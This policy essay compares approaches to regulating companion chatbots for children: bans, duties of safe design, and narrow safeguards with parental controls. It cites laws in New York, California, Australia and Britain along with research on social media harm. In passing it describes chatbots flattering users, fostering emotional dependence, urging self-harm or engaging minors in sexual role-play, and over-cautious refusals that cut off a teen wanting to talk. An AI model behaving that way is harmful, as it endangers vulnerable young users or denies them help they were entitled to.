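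Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, who considers several of the law's categories broad or undefined and asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". For example, the law does not define flattery, so companies must decide whether "great question" counts. A cautious company might remove more warmth than lawmakers intended, or decide that serving minors in New York is not worth the risk.

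### The GUARD Act and other national proposals

The federal GUARD Act would come much closer to a true ban. Senator Josh Hawley and colleagues introduced it in October 2025. The Senate Judiciary Committee later approved it unanimously and reported it to the full Senate on 11 May 2026 as the *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2026* (2026). There is no sign of a floor vote since. *Reps. Foushee, Moore Introduce Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Companion Chatbots* (Office of Representative Valerie Foushee, 2026) describes a House version, which dates from 30 April.

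The original text, the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026), required companies to verify the age of everyone who used a general chatbot. Hawley's later substitute, the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2026* (2026), limits this to "AI companions", though the committee's final wording may differ. When the law took effect, 180 days after enactment, companies would have to freeze every existing companion account until its owner was shown to be an adult, and a stated birth date would not be enough. Companies would have to shut out anyone they found to be a minor, with civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation. Separate offences, with fines of up to $250,000, would apply where a company knew or recklessly disregarded that its chatbot engaged minors in sexual conduct or pushed them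 towards suicide or violence.

The substitute defines a companion as a chatbot that simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction and does at least one of the following: shows persistent affection, responds to a user's emotional disclosures, or keeps up a persona that it presents as a character or social being. A general assistant that comforts a worried student could arguably meet that definition. Tech Policy Press' *AI Is Not Social Media* supports the bill's disclosure rules and its liability for sexual conversations and encouragement of self-harm, but argues that Congress must revise the definition.

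Other national proposals are milder or not binding. *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a different Senate committee unanimously advanced a package that would require AI companies to create "family accounts", through which parents could manage a child's access to chatbots. Bernstein does not count measures that depend on parental consent as recalls, because they let some minors keep access. In November 2025 the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution calling for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions, with access from 13 if parents agree.

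Bernstein cites the GUARD Act and New York's bill as examples of recalls, but neither lets a company get the restriction lifted by submitting evidence of safety. A company can only redesign its chatbot so that the restriction no longer applies. Under New York's bill, it would remove the listed features, which is fairly close to repairing a faulty car. Under the GUARD Act, it would have to turn the chatbot into something other than a companion, so minors still couldn't use a companion that had passed every safety test.

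### The objection that children lose help and hide their use

Critics reply that excluding minors also deprives them of useful products. Ambrose (2026), in *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids' Best Interests on AI Companions*, argues that the bill would cut minors off from beneficial tools and override parents' authority. Ambrose works at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank. In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, the Business Council of New York State similarly objects that an earlier draft of New York's law would deprive minors of educational tools. Companionship may also help some users. Bernstein cites, in a footnote, a study of students who used Replika in which 3% reported that the chatbot had halted their suicidal thoughts. Self-reports can't establish that the chatbot was the cause, but that doesn't justify assuming it had no benefit.

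Exclusion may also lead minors to use chatbots secretly. A 15-year-old who loses access to a well-known chatbot might borrow an adult's account or find an obscure website without crisis alerts or parental controls. His parents would know even less about what he was doing, and he might be slower to tell them if something went wrong.

Bernstein accepts that early restrictions could deprive children of some benefits that nobody yet knows about. She considers this the smaller risk, because societies usually celebrate innovation first and deal with the harm from delayed regulation later, and because governments can lift an age limit if the balance of benefits and harms changes. She argues that companions may bring short-term relief from loneliness but make heavy users lonelier over time. She also argues that a rule can change what companies build even if some children evade it. A government could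 also make Apple and Google remove non-compliant apps from their stores and put pressure on payment companies.

These measures would probably stop many casual users, but a free website needs neither an app store nor a payment company. The children most attached to a companion have the strongest reason to look for such a site, and they may also be the ones who most need the law's protection. New York's approach has less of this problem than the GUARD Act because teenagers there can keep using a restricted version of a mainstream chatbot, with its crisis safeguards in place.

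## The view that companies should owe children a duty of safe design

Other reformers would let minors use chatbots but require companies to make them safe for that age group. The idea first became law in Britain. In 2018 Beeban Kidron, a film-maker who sits in the House of Lords, persuaded Parliament to require a design code for children, and the office of Elizabeth Denham, then the Information Commissioner, wrote it. Denham wanted to protect children within the digital world rather than keep them out of it. A duty of care applies the same idea more broadly. The law requires a service to be reasonably safe for children, and the company has to work out how to achieve that and show its reasoning to a regulator.

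### The case for regulating design

Companies chose many of the features that the families' lawsuits complain about. A company decides whether a persona sends the first message, whether the software stores intimate details, and whether a conversation continues after a user has mentioned suicide five times. It can change each of these and still serve a 14-year-old. The argument is a little weaker for the replies themselves, because a chatbot's habit of agreeing with people is partly an unwanted side effect of training, whereas a social network's engineers set the weights in a feed directly. But the company can test for that habit before release and retrain the model, which outsiders generally can't do.

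Like Bernstein, supporters of a duty stress that the company knows the most about what happens on its product. Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, calculate from OpenAI's figures that more than a million ChatGPT conversations each week involve suicidal thoughts or intent. Children of the Digital Age's *Australia Makes Technology Companies Responsible for Preventing Online Harm* (2026) adds that parents see little of the systems that shape what their children encounter, even with safety settings switched on. But Julie Inman Grant, who heads eSafety, argues that regulators need the power and technical skill to examine the systems themselves rather than depend on what companies report, according to Telecompaper's *eSafety Commissioner calls for greater technical scrutiny of online platforms*.

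A list of banned features can also go out of date quickly. The Addictive Design Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, would bar chatbot features such as typing bubbles and avatars for minors, with penalties of up to $5,000 per affected child, according to IANS's *US Bill Targets Addictive AI Chatbots for Kids* (2026). A company could replace the typing bubbles with a voice that pauses for breath. Australia had a similar problem when drafting its own law. The Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), a draft from September, named five harmful design features, all from social media, including endless feeds and posts that disappear after a set time. Lawmakers added wording about chatbots the next month. The draft's general category, anything that could seriously harm a child, would probably have covered the worst chatbot conduct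 from the start.

Supporters also hold that children have a right to take part in digital life. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, on which the British code draws, gives children rights to information, expression and play as well as protection. Scamps, in *Speaking to the Strengthening Enforcement for Social Media Minimum Age Bill*, told Australia's parliament that online communities can offer young people support they may not find nearby, and that the real task was to make those spaces safer. This argument supports access to some chatbots more than others, because a right to information gives a teenager a strong claim to a homework assistant but a much weaker claim to a romantic companion.

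Fraser and colleagues make the most ambitious case for a duty covering companion chatbots. They accept age checks and content filters, which they call "locks and blocks", but argue that dependency can build up over months without any single reply that a filter would catch. Reminders that the chatbot isn't human help only some users, since people can know this and still become attached. The law often places heavier obligations on those who profit from other people's reliance on them, and Fraser and colleagues would extend that principle to companies that sell companionship. These companies would have to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm and act in users' best interests, not just complete a checklist. Ciriello holds an honorary advisory post with eSafety, so the paper is not entirely independent of the regulator.

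### Britain's children's code and Online Safety Act

In practice, these duties work as a repeated cycle in which the company writes down how its product could harm children, changes the product to reduce those risks, and makes the safest settings the default. An outside auditor may check the work. The regulator can demand the records and, if the company has done too little, order changes or impose a fine.

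The UK's Age Appropriate Design Code has fifteen standards and applies to online services that under-18s are likely to use, even if the company intended them for adults. Companies must put the child's best interests first. Privacy settings must be high by default, so location tracking and profiling are off unless the company has a compelling reason to turn them on. The company must assess the risks of its data use and collect only the data it needs for the part of the service the child is using. It may not nudge children into weakening their privacy. The code is based on data protection law, which allows the regulator to demand information, carry out audits and impose fines of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

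Nearly all chatbots handle personal data, so the code and the law behind it already apply to them. In October 2023 the Information Commissioner's Office sent Snap a preliminary enforcement notice over My AI, the chatbot inside Snapchat. The regulator had provisionally found that Snap had not properly assessed the risks to children's privacy. It closed the case in May 2024, after Snap carried out a more thorough assessment. But data protection law is a poor fit for a persona that begs a lonely child not to log off, because most of the harm comes from the conversation rather than from the use of the child's information.

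The Online Safety Act deals with content more directly. Services that children are likely to use must assess the risks to different age groups and take proportionate measures against those risks. They must prevent children of any age from encountering pornography or material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, and must protect children from other material, such as bullying and violent content. Ofcom, which enforces the Act, can require information and impose fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. A company that follows Ofcom's codes of practice counts as having met its duties. Fraser and colleagues regard this as a retreat, because Britain set out to create a broad duty but, under pressure for certainty, ended up with fairly specific rules.

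The Act, as Parliament passed it in 2023, covers only some chatbots. It applies to services where users share content with one another, search services, and services that provide pornography. Ofcom explained in November 2024 that this includes an app where users create characters for other people to talk to, and a chatbot that searches several websites. A companion chatbot falls outside the Act if its users cannot share characters or other content with one another and it neither searches several websites nor generates pornography. In February 2026 the government promised to bring all chatbots under the Act's duties on illegal content, but those duties alone would not cover a lawful conversation that makes a child dependent on a chatbot.

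### Australia's Digital Duty of Care

Australia passed a broader duty on 25 November 2026. It covers games, apps and AI chatbots as well as social media, and the Senate approved it by 36 votes to 23 after the government made a deal with the Greens, according to McGuirk's *Australia passes online safety law* (2026). It takes effect in a year. *Digital duty of care* (2026), by the law firm Mallesons, notes that the duty will replace the existing industry codes, including those on age-restricted material that now apply to chatbots.

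The September draft required a company to provide a safe online environment "so far as is reasonably practicable". To judge what is practicable, a company or court would weigh how likely and how serious the harm is, what the company knew or should have known, and which remedies are available. It would then consider whether the remedies' cost or effect on privacy is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The law as passed requires written risk assessments every year (Smalley, 2026, *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*). The Greens secured a right for users to sue and raised the maximum fine from A$109 million to as much as 5% of global revenue (Stan, 2026, *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech*; McGuirk).

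The clause on companionship came from Kate Chaney, an independent member of the House. In the version the House passed in October, it applies where a chatbot's output or behaviour "simulates emotional intimacy and encourages or fosters a child's dependence on it" as a substitute for relationships with people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Chatbot Emotional Intimacy Ban Bill Passes House* (2026). This wording requires both intimacy and dependence, so it is narrower than Stan's description of the law as barring chatbots from building emotional intimacy with children. A persona that tells a child it missed her simulates intimacy, but the regulator would also have to show that it encourages her to depend on it instead of on people, which would probably take many weeks of conversation logs. The clause does not stop children from using chatbots, according to Telecompaper's *Australia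 tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions*.

### California's Adam's Law

California's SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, combines a duty to assess risk with a list of specific protections. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, and most of its obligations begin on 1 July 2027. It covers any chatbot that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, which probably includes some general assistants (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*).

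In California, a company must either determine each user's age or give everyone, including adults, the protections for minors. Many other state laws protect a minor only once the company knows, or has reason to know, the user's age, which gives companies a reason not to find out. For apps, California's age check will mostly consist of receiving an age bracket from the phone's operating system. For websites, the state's proposed rules would accept a face scan, government identification or a cryptographic proof of age, but not the user's own statement.

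Companies that let children use their chatbots must assess the risk of physical, financial, severe psychological, privacy and discrimination harms before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot. They must publish a child safety policy, undergo independent audits and offer parental controls. Long-term memory and push notifications must be off by default. If a child faces a credible and imminent risk of suicide, the company must alert a linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line.

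A company that identifies and excludes minors avoids nearly all of these requirements and only has to check ages and publish how it does so. For a small companion app with few teenage customers, excluding minors may well be cheaper than an audit, so a law meant to help children use chatbots safely could lead some companies to ban them.

### A worked risk assessment

Suppose a company in Australia wants to launch a persona called Robin that remembers what users tell it. On Monday a 14-year-old tells Robin that nobody has sat with her at lunch since she changed schools. On Thursday night her phone lights up with a message from Robin asking whether lunch was any better. The September draft would require the company to identify the foreseeable risks and the features behind them, estimate their likelihood and severity, and record what it will do. Part of the assessment might look like this:

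| Risk | Feature behind it | Likelihood and severity | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| She turns to Robin instead of classmates | Remembered loneliness; messages that restart the conversation | Fairly common; builds up over months | Robin never writes first, and suggests people she could talk to |
| Someone else reads what she disclosed | Lock-screen notifications; stored conversations | Occasional; can be serious | Notifications off; personal disclosures deleted after 30 days |
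| Robin keeps returning to a painful subject | Old disclosures placed in front of the model | Less common; can be serious | Robin remembers hobbies and schoolwork but not distress |
| The software misses a worsening crisis | Safety checks that look at one conversation at a time | Rare; can be fatal | A separate safety record, with human review and crisis referral |

The last two measures conflict. If Robin has no memory that she was upset, it can't keep bringing the subject up, but the software also loses the context that would make a vague remark next week alarming. Keeping a safety record that the persona can't use solves much of this problem, but it requires storing very sensitive information about a child.

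The company must also record how well it expects the measures to work, and why. Suppose Robin has 50,000 users aged 13 to 17, and 3% of them, or 1,500, talk to it for more than two hours a day. In an eight-week trial with randomly chosen users, the measures reduce this to 2%, which would mean 500 fewer heavy users. They cost A$400,000 a year in lost subscriptions, or A$800 for each of those 500 teenagers. The company would struggle to argue that this cost was grossly disproportionate. But eight weeks is too short to show what happens to friendships, so the company should schedule another review well before the annual deadline.

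Under the draft, eSafety could require the company to hand over the assessment within 30 days. If the company had found the 1,500 heavy users and done nothing, the document would be strong evidence against it. A cynical company might therefore prefer not to look for such users, so it matters that the draft also considers what a company ought to have known.

California would require the company to start with Robin's memory and notifications switched off. New York's 12-hour limit would prevent Robin from using Monday's disclosure on Thursday, regardless of the trial's results. A duty of care gives the company more freedom to keep a useful feature, but also much more room to dispute what the law requires.

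### Objections that the duty is vague and invites over-removal

Critics of the Australian law object mainly to how much it leaves open to interpretation. In *Comments to Australia's Senate Standing Committees on Environment and Communications*, Johnson and Ambrose (2026) argue that its broad definitions make compliance harder and that a right to sue would lead to frivolous cases. Reuters reports in *Australia regulator rejects warning of internet safety bill chilling free speech* (2026) that Meta, TikTok and Snap told a Senate inquiry the bill could give regulators too much discretion over what counts as harmful. A Google executive said the bill's age-check rule might force the company to bar under-18s from Gmail.

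Companies facing large fines may also remove too much. The Queensland Council for Civil Liberties' *Digital Duty of Care* calls the loss of legitimate expression almost inevitable, because companies will err on the side of caution. On a chatbot, this would mostly mean refusals. A 14-year-old who mentions feeling hopeless might get a crisis number and an abrupt end to the conversation, when she wanted to talk about a bad week.

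Inman Grant told the inquiry that she had seen no sign of companies over-censoring, particularly in the past two years, and that they try to show as much material as possible. She attributed most excessive removal to automated systems without human oversight, rather than to pressure from regulators. This is only partly reassuring, because the new fines are much larger and a company that has to check millions of conversations will probably rely on automated systems.

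The draft's basic standard is less open to the charge of vagueness than the definitions of harm. Its test of what is reasonably practicable closely follows Australian workplace safety law, which employers and courts have applied for years. But emotional dependence is harder to recognise than an unguarded machine in a factory. In *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, Roeingh (2026) raises the same difficulty about a European Commission proposal to stop chatbots from creating emotional dependencies in minors, and asks how a company could test for harm that may only emerge over time.

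Inman Grant said that lawmakers should define harmful content more narrowly if they found the wording too vague, and that more specific terms would help her enforce the duty. But narrower definitions would make the duty more like the lists it was supposed to improve on. Fraser and colleagues would keep the duty general and have regulators and companies continually update guidance on how to meet it. That would give companies more certainty, but as in Britain, they might come to treat the guidance as all they have to do.

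## The view that narrow safeguards and parents should come first

Supporters of the third approach would require only a few specific protections, such as a response to suicidal statements, and give parents tools to adjust the rest. Ambrose's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) makes the fullest case for this approach. Her employer, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), lists Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Meta and Microsoft among its larger donors in *Our Supporters*. Several of these companies make chatbots that stricter rules would restrict, which is a reason to read her arguments closely. But the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that gets much of its money from individual donors, reaches some of the same conclusions.

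### Why supporters oppose broad restrictions

Ambrose argues that research does not show chatbots or social media harming health on a scale close to that of cigarettes, and that "addiction" is not a medically accurate word for heavy chatbot use. Cigarettes also all contain similar dangerous compounds, whereas chatbots vary considerably, so evidence against one chatbot may not apply to another. She accepts that the deaths of several young users show a need for regulation, but wants it to address documented harms. However, she also calls the effects of companion chatbots under-researched, and thin research can't show whether harm is rare or common. Bernstein draws the opposite conclusion from the same lack of research.

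Supporters also stress what minors would lose if their access to chatbots were restricted. Ambrose cites a 2025 study in which one in eight adolescents used chatbots for mental-health advice, and notes that shortages of mental-health professionals affect more than 122 million Americans. Some teenagers ask chatbots about things they don't feel safe raising at home, including LGBTQ identity. For a gay 15-year-old with hostile parents, a private conversation with a chatbot may be the least risky way to ask a question.

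These figures measure demand rather than benefit, because a teenager who seeks advice may get bad advice. In The State News' *AI companion chatbots regulations are being reevaluated as they expand* (2026), Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and information at Michigan State University, makes the more modest claim that chatbots could help if they lead young people to connect with other people. Young people overwhelmingly tell her that they value human support, but many lack it or feel that they do. Even ITIF conceded, in *AI Companions Risk Over-Regulation with State Legislation*, that companions that tell users what they want to hear could create unhealthy attachments, and that children are especially at risk.

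Age checks also burden adults. Suppose a chatbot has ten million users and one in twenty is under 18. To find those 500,000 minors, the company must also check 9.5 million adults. If its software wrongly classifies 2% of the adults as minors, 190,000 people must submit a face scan or identification to get the full service back. EFF adds that a law can lead to such checks without mentioning them. If a company is liable whenever it had reason to believe a user was a minor, its safest course is to check everyone.

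The last argument is that rules copied from social media and pornography sites will fail again. Researchers at New York University point out in Tech Policy Press' *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots* (2025) that many American age-check laws apply only if about a third of a site's content is pornographic. That share can't be measured for a chatbot, because it has no stock of content. Strict rules might also push children towards models they can run on their own computers, beyond regulators' reach.

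But this argument doesn't clearly favour narrow safeguards. The same researchers think that requiring companies to test their models and reduce foreseeable harms might suit chatbots better, although they doubt it would be easy to enforce. Parental controls were also tried as a remedy for social media, and Bernstein counts them among the failures.

### What they would require instead

Ambrose would start by having Congress require operating systems to offer a "child flag", a setting that a parent can switch on when setting up a phone or computer. The device would then signal to apps and websites that its user is a child, and services with age-restricted material would have to check for the signal and block that material. Adults would not have to prove their age. But a child whose parents never set the flag, or who borrows an unflagged laptop, would be treated as an adult. New York's new law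 instead treats everyone as a minor until a check shows otherwise.

Her other proposals mostly target specific conduct. Companies would have to refer suicidal users to help and label paid content in replies. Chatbots that offer mental-health care would have to meet standards comparable to those for human professionals. She points to a Utah law that requires licensed therapists to help develop such chatbots and requires testing to ensure they pose no greater risk than therapy with a person. Parents, rather than lawmakers, would decide about features such as a companion that acts "sad" when a child misses a day.

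She would also leave flattery to parental settings, partly because people disagree about where politeness ends and flattery begins. She argues that users want affirming chatbots, citing a study in *Science* that found they preferred sycophantic models even when the advice was bad. That finding could just as well support regulation, because competition won't correct the problem if users prefer the chatbot that gives them worse advice, and a 13-year-old is unlikely to ask for a blunter one. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) cites Stanford research in which AI answers endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than human answers did.

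Ambrose wants laws to distinguish companion apps from general assistants, so that a rule about emotional attachment does not burden a shopping chatbot. That distinction is easy to apply to a shopping chatbot but much harder to apply to ChatGPT, because many teenagers take their personal problems to general assistants, and the Raines' suit concerns a general assistant.

### California's SB 243

In 2025 California's legislature sent Governor Gavin Newsom two bills on companion chatbots. AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering minors a companion that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or engage in sexual conversations. Newsom vetoed it and signed the narrower SB 243, which is among the laws closest to this third view.

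The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as one that meets a user's social needs and sustains a relationship, a definition Adam's Law later adopted. The bill exempts customer service tools, video game characters that can only discuss the game, and simple voice assistants. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank with corporate members, warns in *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* that companies may remain unsure whether the definition covers general-purpose chatbots.

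Some of the duties protect users of every age. A company must say clearly that its chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might think it was human. It must also warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. It may not run the chatbot without a published protocol for preventing content about suicide or self-harm, and the protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service.

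Three more duties apply only when the company knows that the user is a minor:

- It must tell the user that the chatbot is AI.
- At least every three hours during a continuing conversation, it must remind the user to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human.
- It must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or directly telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct.

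These duties are limited. The student who spent forty minutes seeking reassurance about his chemistry test would never see a break reminder. The sexual content rule covers images and direct urging, so it may not apply to much of the written role-play that the Florida and Texas families described.

From July 2027, companies must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many crisis referrals they made and what protocols they use. The office will publish the data. But the law doesn't require companies to report how many users they have or what happened after a referral. If one company reports 10,000 referrals and another reports 1,000, the first may have more users, better detection or a more harmful product.

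Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. Families can therefore sue without relying on a regulator, although they must show an injury.

In California, Adam's Law deletes SB 243's three duties towards known minors and replaces them with stricter ones from 1 July 2027. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) sets no separate date for the deletion, which would ordinarily take effect on 1 January 2027. That appears to leave six months in which state law won't require break reminders for minors. SB 243's crisis protocol, annual reports and right to sue remain.

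### How the state laws compare

Twelve states had companion chatbot laws by 1 September 2026, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). California's Adam's Law and New York's S9051B followed in September and October, bringing the total to at least fourteen laws in the same twelve states. Many more may follow, since the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year. An August version of the tracker (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) also includes Maine, New Hampshire and Utah because it covers chatbot laws that are not specifically about companions.

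The comparison below draws mainly on Tobey and colleagues, who are lawyers. Most of the reminder intervals come from MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). Hawaii's comes from Gluck and Fryc, who also report an hourly reminder for minors in Georgia.

| Subject | What the laws share | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Products covered | Chatbots that hold ongoing conversations | Most cover only human-like chatbots that sustain a relationship. Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any that simulate human conversation. All but Hawaii exempt business tools. |
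| Notice that the chatbot is AI | Required in all twelve states | Every three hours for all users in Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, New York and Rhode Island; every three hours for minors in California, Idaho, Nebraska and Oregon; hourly for minors in Connecticut, Hawaii and Washington |
| Suicidal statements | All twelve require companies to detect them and refer users to help | Connecticut and Rhode Island add threats to others. Georgia and Washington add eating disorders. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require stronger steps for repeated or severe signs. |
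| Extra protection for minors | Usually reasonable measures against sexual content, emotional manipulation and engagement features | Rhode Island has none, and New York had none before S9051B. Connecticut bars offering minors a chatbot that could foreseeably cause listed harms. |
| Knowing a user's age | In most states, the extra duties begin once a company knows or should know that it is dealing with a minor | Colorado and Georgia require reasonable efforts to estimate age, in Georgia only where the risk of sexual material justifies it. The newest California and New York laws require an age check or child protections for everyone. |
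| Professional claims | Several states bar chatbots from posing as mental-health professionals | Colorado adds other professions, including dietitians and lawyers. |
| Start date | All twelve states will have a law in force during 2027 | New York, California and Hawaii already do. |

Enforcement also varies by state. Californians can sue under SB 243, while New York's first AI companion law relies on the attorney general, who can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*.

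Ambrose fears that a patchwork of state laws will burden companies without protecting children. This is less of a problem than the number of bills suggests, because the bills share a core of notices and crisis referrals, and a company could adopt the strictest version of these everywhere. The definitions and the rules for minors are harder to reconcile. Companies also have a strong interest in whom the definitions cover. McQue (2026) reports in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* that they are trying to write state rules that exempt some of their key products.

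### What parental controls show a parent

Many parental controls, including ChatGPT's, change how a chatbot works without letting a parent read what a child tells it. Adam's Law will require such controls in California. By default, a child will be able to chat for one hour at a time and two hours a day. A linked parent can change those limits or, for a child under 16, switch off access. If no parent links an account, the limits stay in place.

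Where a product shows usage times, parents can learn little from them about what their child is doing. The parents of the chemistry student might learn that he was on ChatGPT for forty minutes at eleven at night, but not whether he was practising or panicking.

Alerts give parents more information, but they depend on software that makes mistakes. Suppose a million teenagers have linked accounts and 5,000 of them have a serious crisis in a given month. Software that detects 80% of crises would alert 4,000 families and miss 1,000. If it also wrongly flagged 1% of the other 995,000 teenagers, 9,950 families would get false alarms, so about seven in ten alerts would be wrong. Human review could reduce the false alarms, but strangers would then read teenagers' most private messages.

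A parent could avoid relying on alerts by reading all of a child's chats. The CHATBOT Act, a federal bill from Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz, goes furthest in this direction. The Senate Commerce Committee's *CHATBOT Act One Pager* (2026) emphasises that it would require family accounts for children under 13. EFF objects that companies would also have to offer such accounts to teenagers' parents, with a "full record of the conversations and activity" and tools to analyse it. Hackers or the other side in a family lawsuit might then seek those records. EFF notes that a 17-year-old needs no parental permission to borrow a library book or use Wikipedia. That comparison works well when a teenager asks a chatbot homework questions, but less well when the chatbot has a persona that remembers her and prompts her to come back.

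Ambrose likes the bill's customisable controls but shares the concern about transcripts, especially for children whose parents don't act in their best interests. The America First Policy Institute's *Child Safety Through Parental Authority* gives more weight to parents' rights. The institute, a conservative think tank that American law does not require to name its donors publicly, argues that companies now force parents to choose between blocking AI entirely and being unable to see what their children encounter. Supporters of parental choice disagree about how much privacy a teenager should have from a parent. Adam's Law takes a middle course on suicide alerts. A company must tell the child that it is notifying a parent, but it need not notify a parent if doing so could put the child in serious danger.

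A chatbot's own controls don't cover a second account, a friend's phone or a different app. Device controls cover more, but they depend on accurate information, such as an app's age rating. According to the America First Policy Institute, the parents of the 17-year-old in the Texas suit against Character.AI had banned social media at home and set his Apple device to block apps rated above 12+. Apple's store rated Character.AI 12+, so the block didn't stop him from downloading it at 15.

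### Whether parents and notices can carry the weight

That family was paying attention, but many parents have less time or technical confidence. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Online Safety Controls* describes existing tools as underused, hard to navigate and often ineffective. A child who turns to a chatbot because nobody at home listens is less likely to have a parent who sets up controls. According to IAPP's *Age content restrictions could be coming next for AI chatbots*, Matthew Raine, Adam's father, told senators that parental controls were "the very, very minimum" and did not address the systemic problem.

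Ambrose proposes simpler tools, so that a parent sets a child's age once per device instead of once per app. She also notes that children get around bans and time limits by using their parents' accounts, so stricter laws don't remove the need for attentive parents. California's protective defaults may be a better answer, because they work even if a parent does nothing. But if children's protection comes mainly from defaults, the law is protecting them through product design, much as supporters of a duty of care want.

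Notices have a different problem, since most users already know they are talking to software. Campos-Castillo and her colleague Linnea Laestadius found no indication that reminders discourage attachment. They argue that reminders might even strengthen it, because some people confide in a chatbot in the belief that a machine won't judge them. A reminder that nobody is there could also distress a lonely user. Ambrose agrees that people ignore warning labels, and compares them to the cookie banners most users click through. She would let companies decide whether to send break reminders, and would rather teach children how chatbots work.

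A notice can still correct a false belief, such as a child's belief that a persona is a real therapist. The crisis protocol is probably the more valuable part of these laws, because it doesn't depend on a user reading a disclaimer. But a user can also ignore a referral, as the dispute over Adam Raine's death illustrates. Oregon's law tries to deal with this by requiring the company to intervene further, drawing on clinical best practice, if a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis information.

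## How strong the evidence of harm is

Supporters of the three approaches disagree about how much proof a government needs before it acts. Bernstein would keep minors out while the effects are uncertain, Ambrose would regulate only documented harms, and a duty of care falls between the two. Researchers have studied teenagers and social media for well over a decade without agreeing on how much harm social media does. The research on chatbots is newer and smaller, and the best studies are of adults.

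### Why the social media question stayed open

On average, teenagers who use more digital technology are only slightly less happy. In *The Association Between Adolescent Well-Being and Digital Technology Use*, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski (2019) analysed surveys of 355,358 adolescents. Technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their wellbeing, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.06.

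Correlations also don't show whether social media use or distress came first. Lonely teenagers may go online for company, and *I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025) cites a meta-analysis in which loneliness predicted more use of social networks. *Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms During Early Adolescence* (Nagata and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite order among 11,876 American children. When a child's use rose above her own average, her depressive symptoms tended to be higher a year later, but a rise in symptoms did not predict more use. Comparing each child with herself rules out fixed differences between families as the explanation, but not events that affect both use and symptoms, such as a change of school.

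Some studies come closer to showing that social media causes harm. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) used Facebook's gradual spread across American colleges between 2004 and 2006 to estimate its effect. After Facebook arrived, students' mental health worsened by about 0.085 standard deviations relative to students at colleges that did not yet have it, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 47th. But the study covered only college students, and Facebook had no news feed for most of that period.

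Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, paid adults to leave one of the two services for six weeks before the 2020 US election. Compared with people who left for only one week, emotional state improved by 0.06 standard deviations among 19,857 Facebook users and by 0.04 among 15,585 Instagram users. Because people were randomly assigned to leave for one week or six, the trial can show whether the longer break caused the improvement. It did not test what would happen if a whole school left at once, which could differ because a teenager who quits alone may miss out on her friends' plans.

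Effects also vary from one child to another. Ine Beyens and colleagues questioned 63 Dutch teenagers several times a day for a week for *The Effect of Social Media on Well-Being Differs from Adolescent to Adolescent* (2020). After looking at other people's posts, 46% tended to feel better, 10% tended to feel worse and the rest felt no different. What teenagers do online may matter too. The White Hatter's *Digitally Connected but Lonely?* (2026) describes a Child Mind Institute report in which 72% of teenagers said doing things together online helped them feel connected. In the same report, heavy passive scrolling was associated with greater loneliness.

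Companies could have answered many of these questions, because they know what each user saw and for how long. Outside researchers mostly had to rely on teenagers' estimates of their own use, which tend to be inaccurate. Internal Facebook documents disclosed by Frances Haugen included a survey in which 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. Self-reports like this don't prove cause, but before then parents and regulators didn't have access even to those.

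Expert reviews have reached different conclusions. In 2023 a committee of the US National Academies found that the research did not show that social media changed adolescents' health across the whole population. *World Happiness Report 2026* (Helliwell, Layard and colleagues, 2026), the latest large review, examined why youth happiness had fallen so far in some countries and not in others. Heavy social media use appears to have contributed to the fall in some English-speaking countries, especially among girls, according to Reuters' *Heavy Social Media Use Found to Erode Well-Being of Young Adults* (2026). Young people who spent more than five hours a day on social media were markedly less happy than others.

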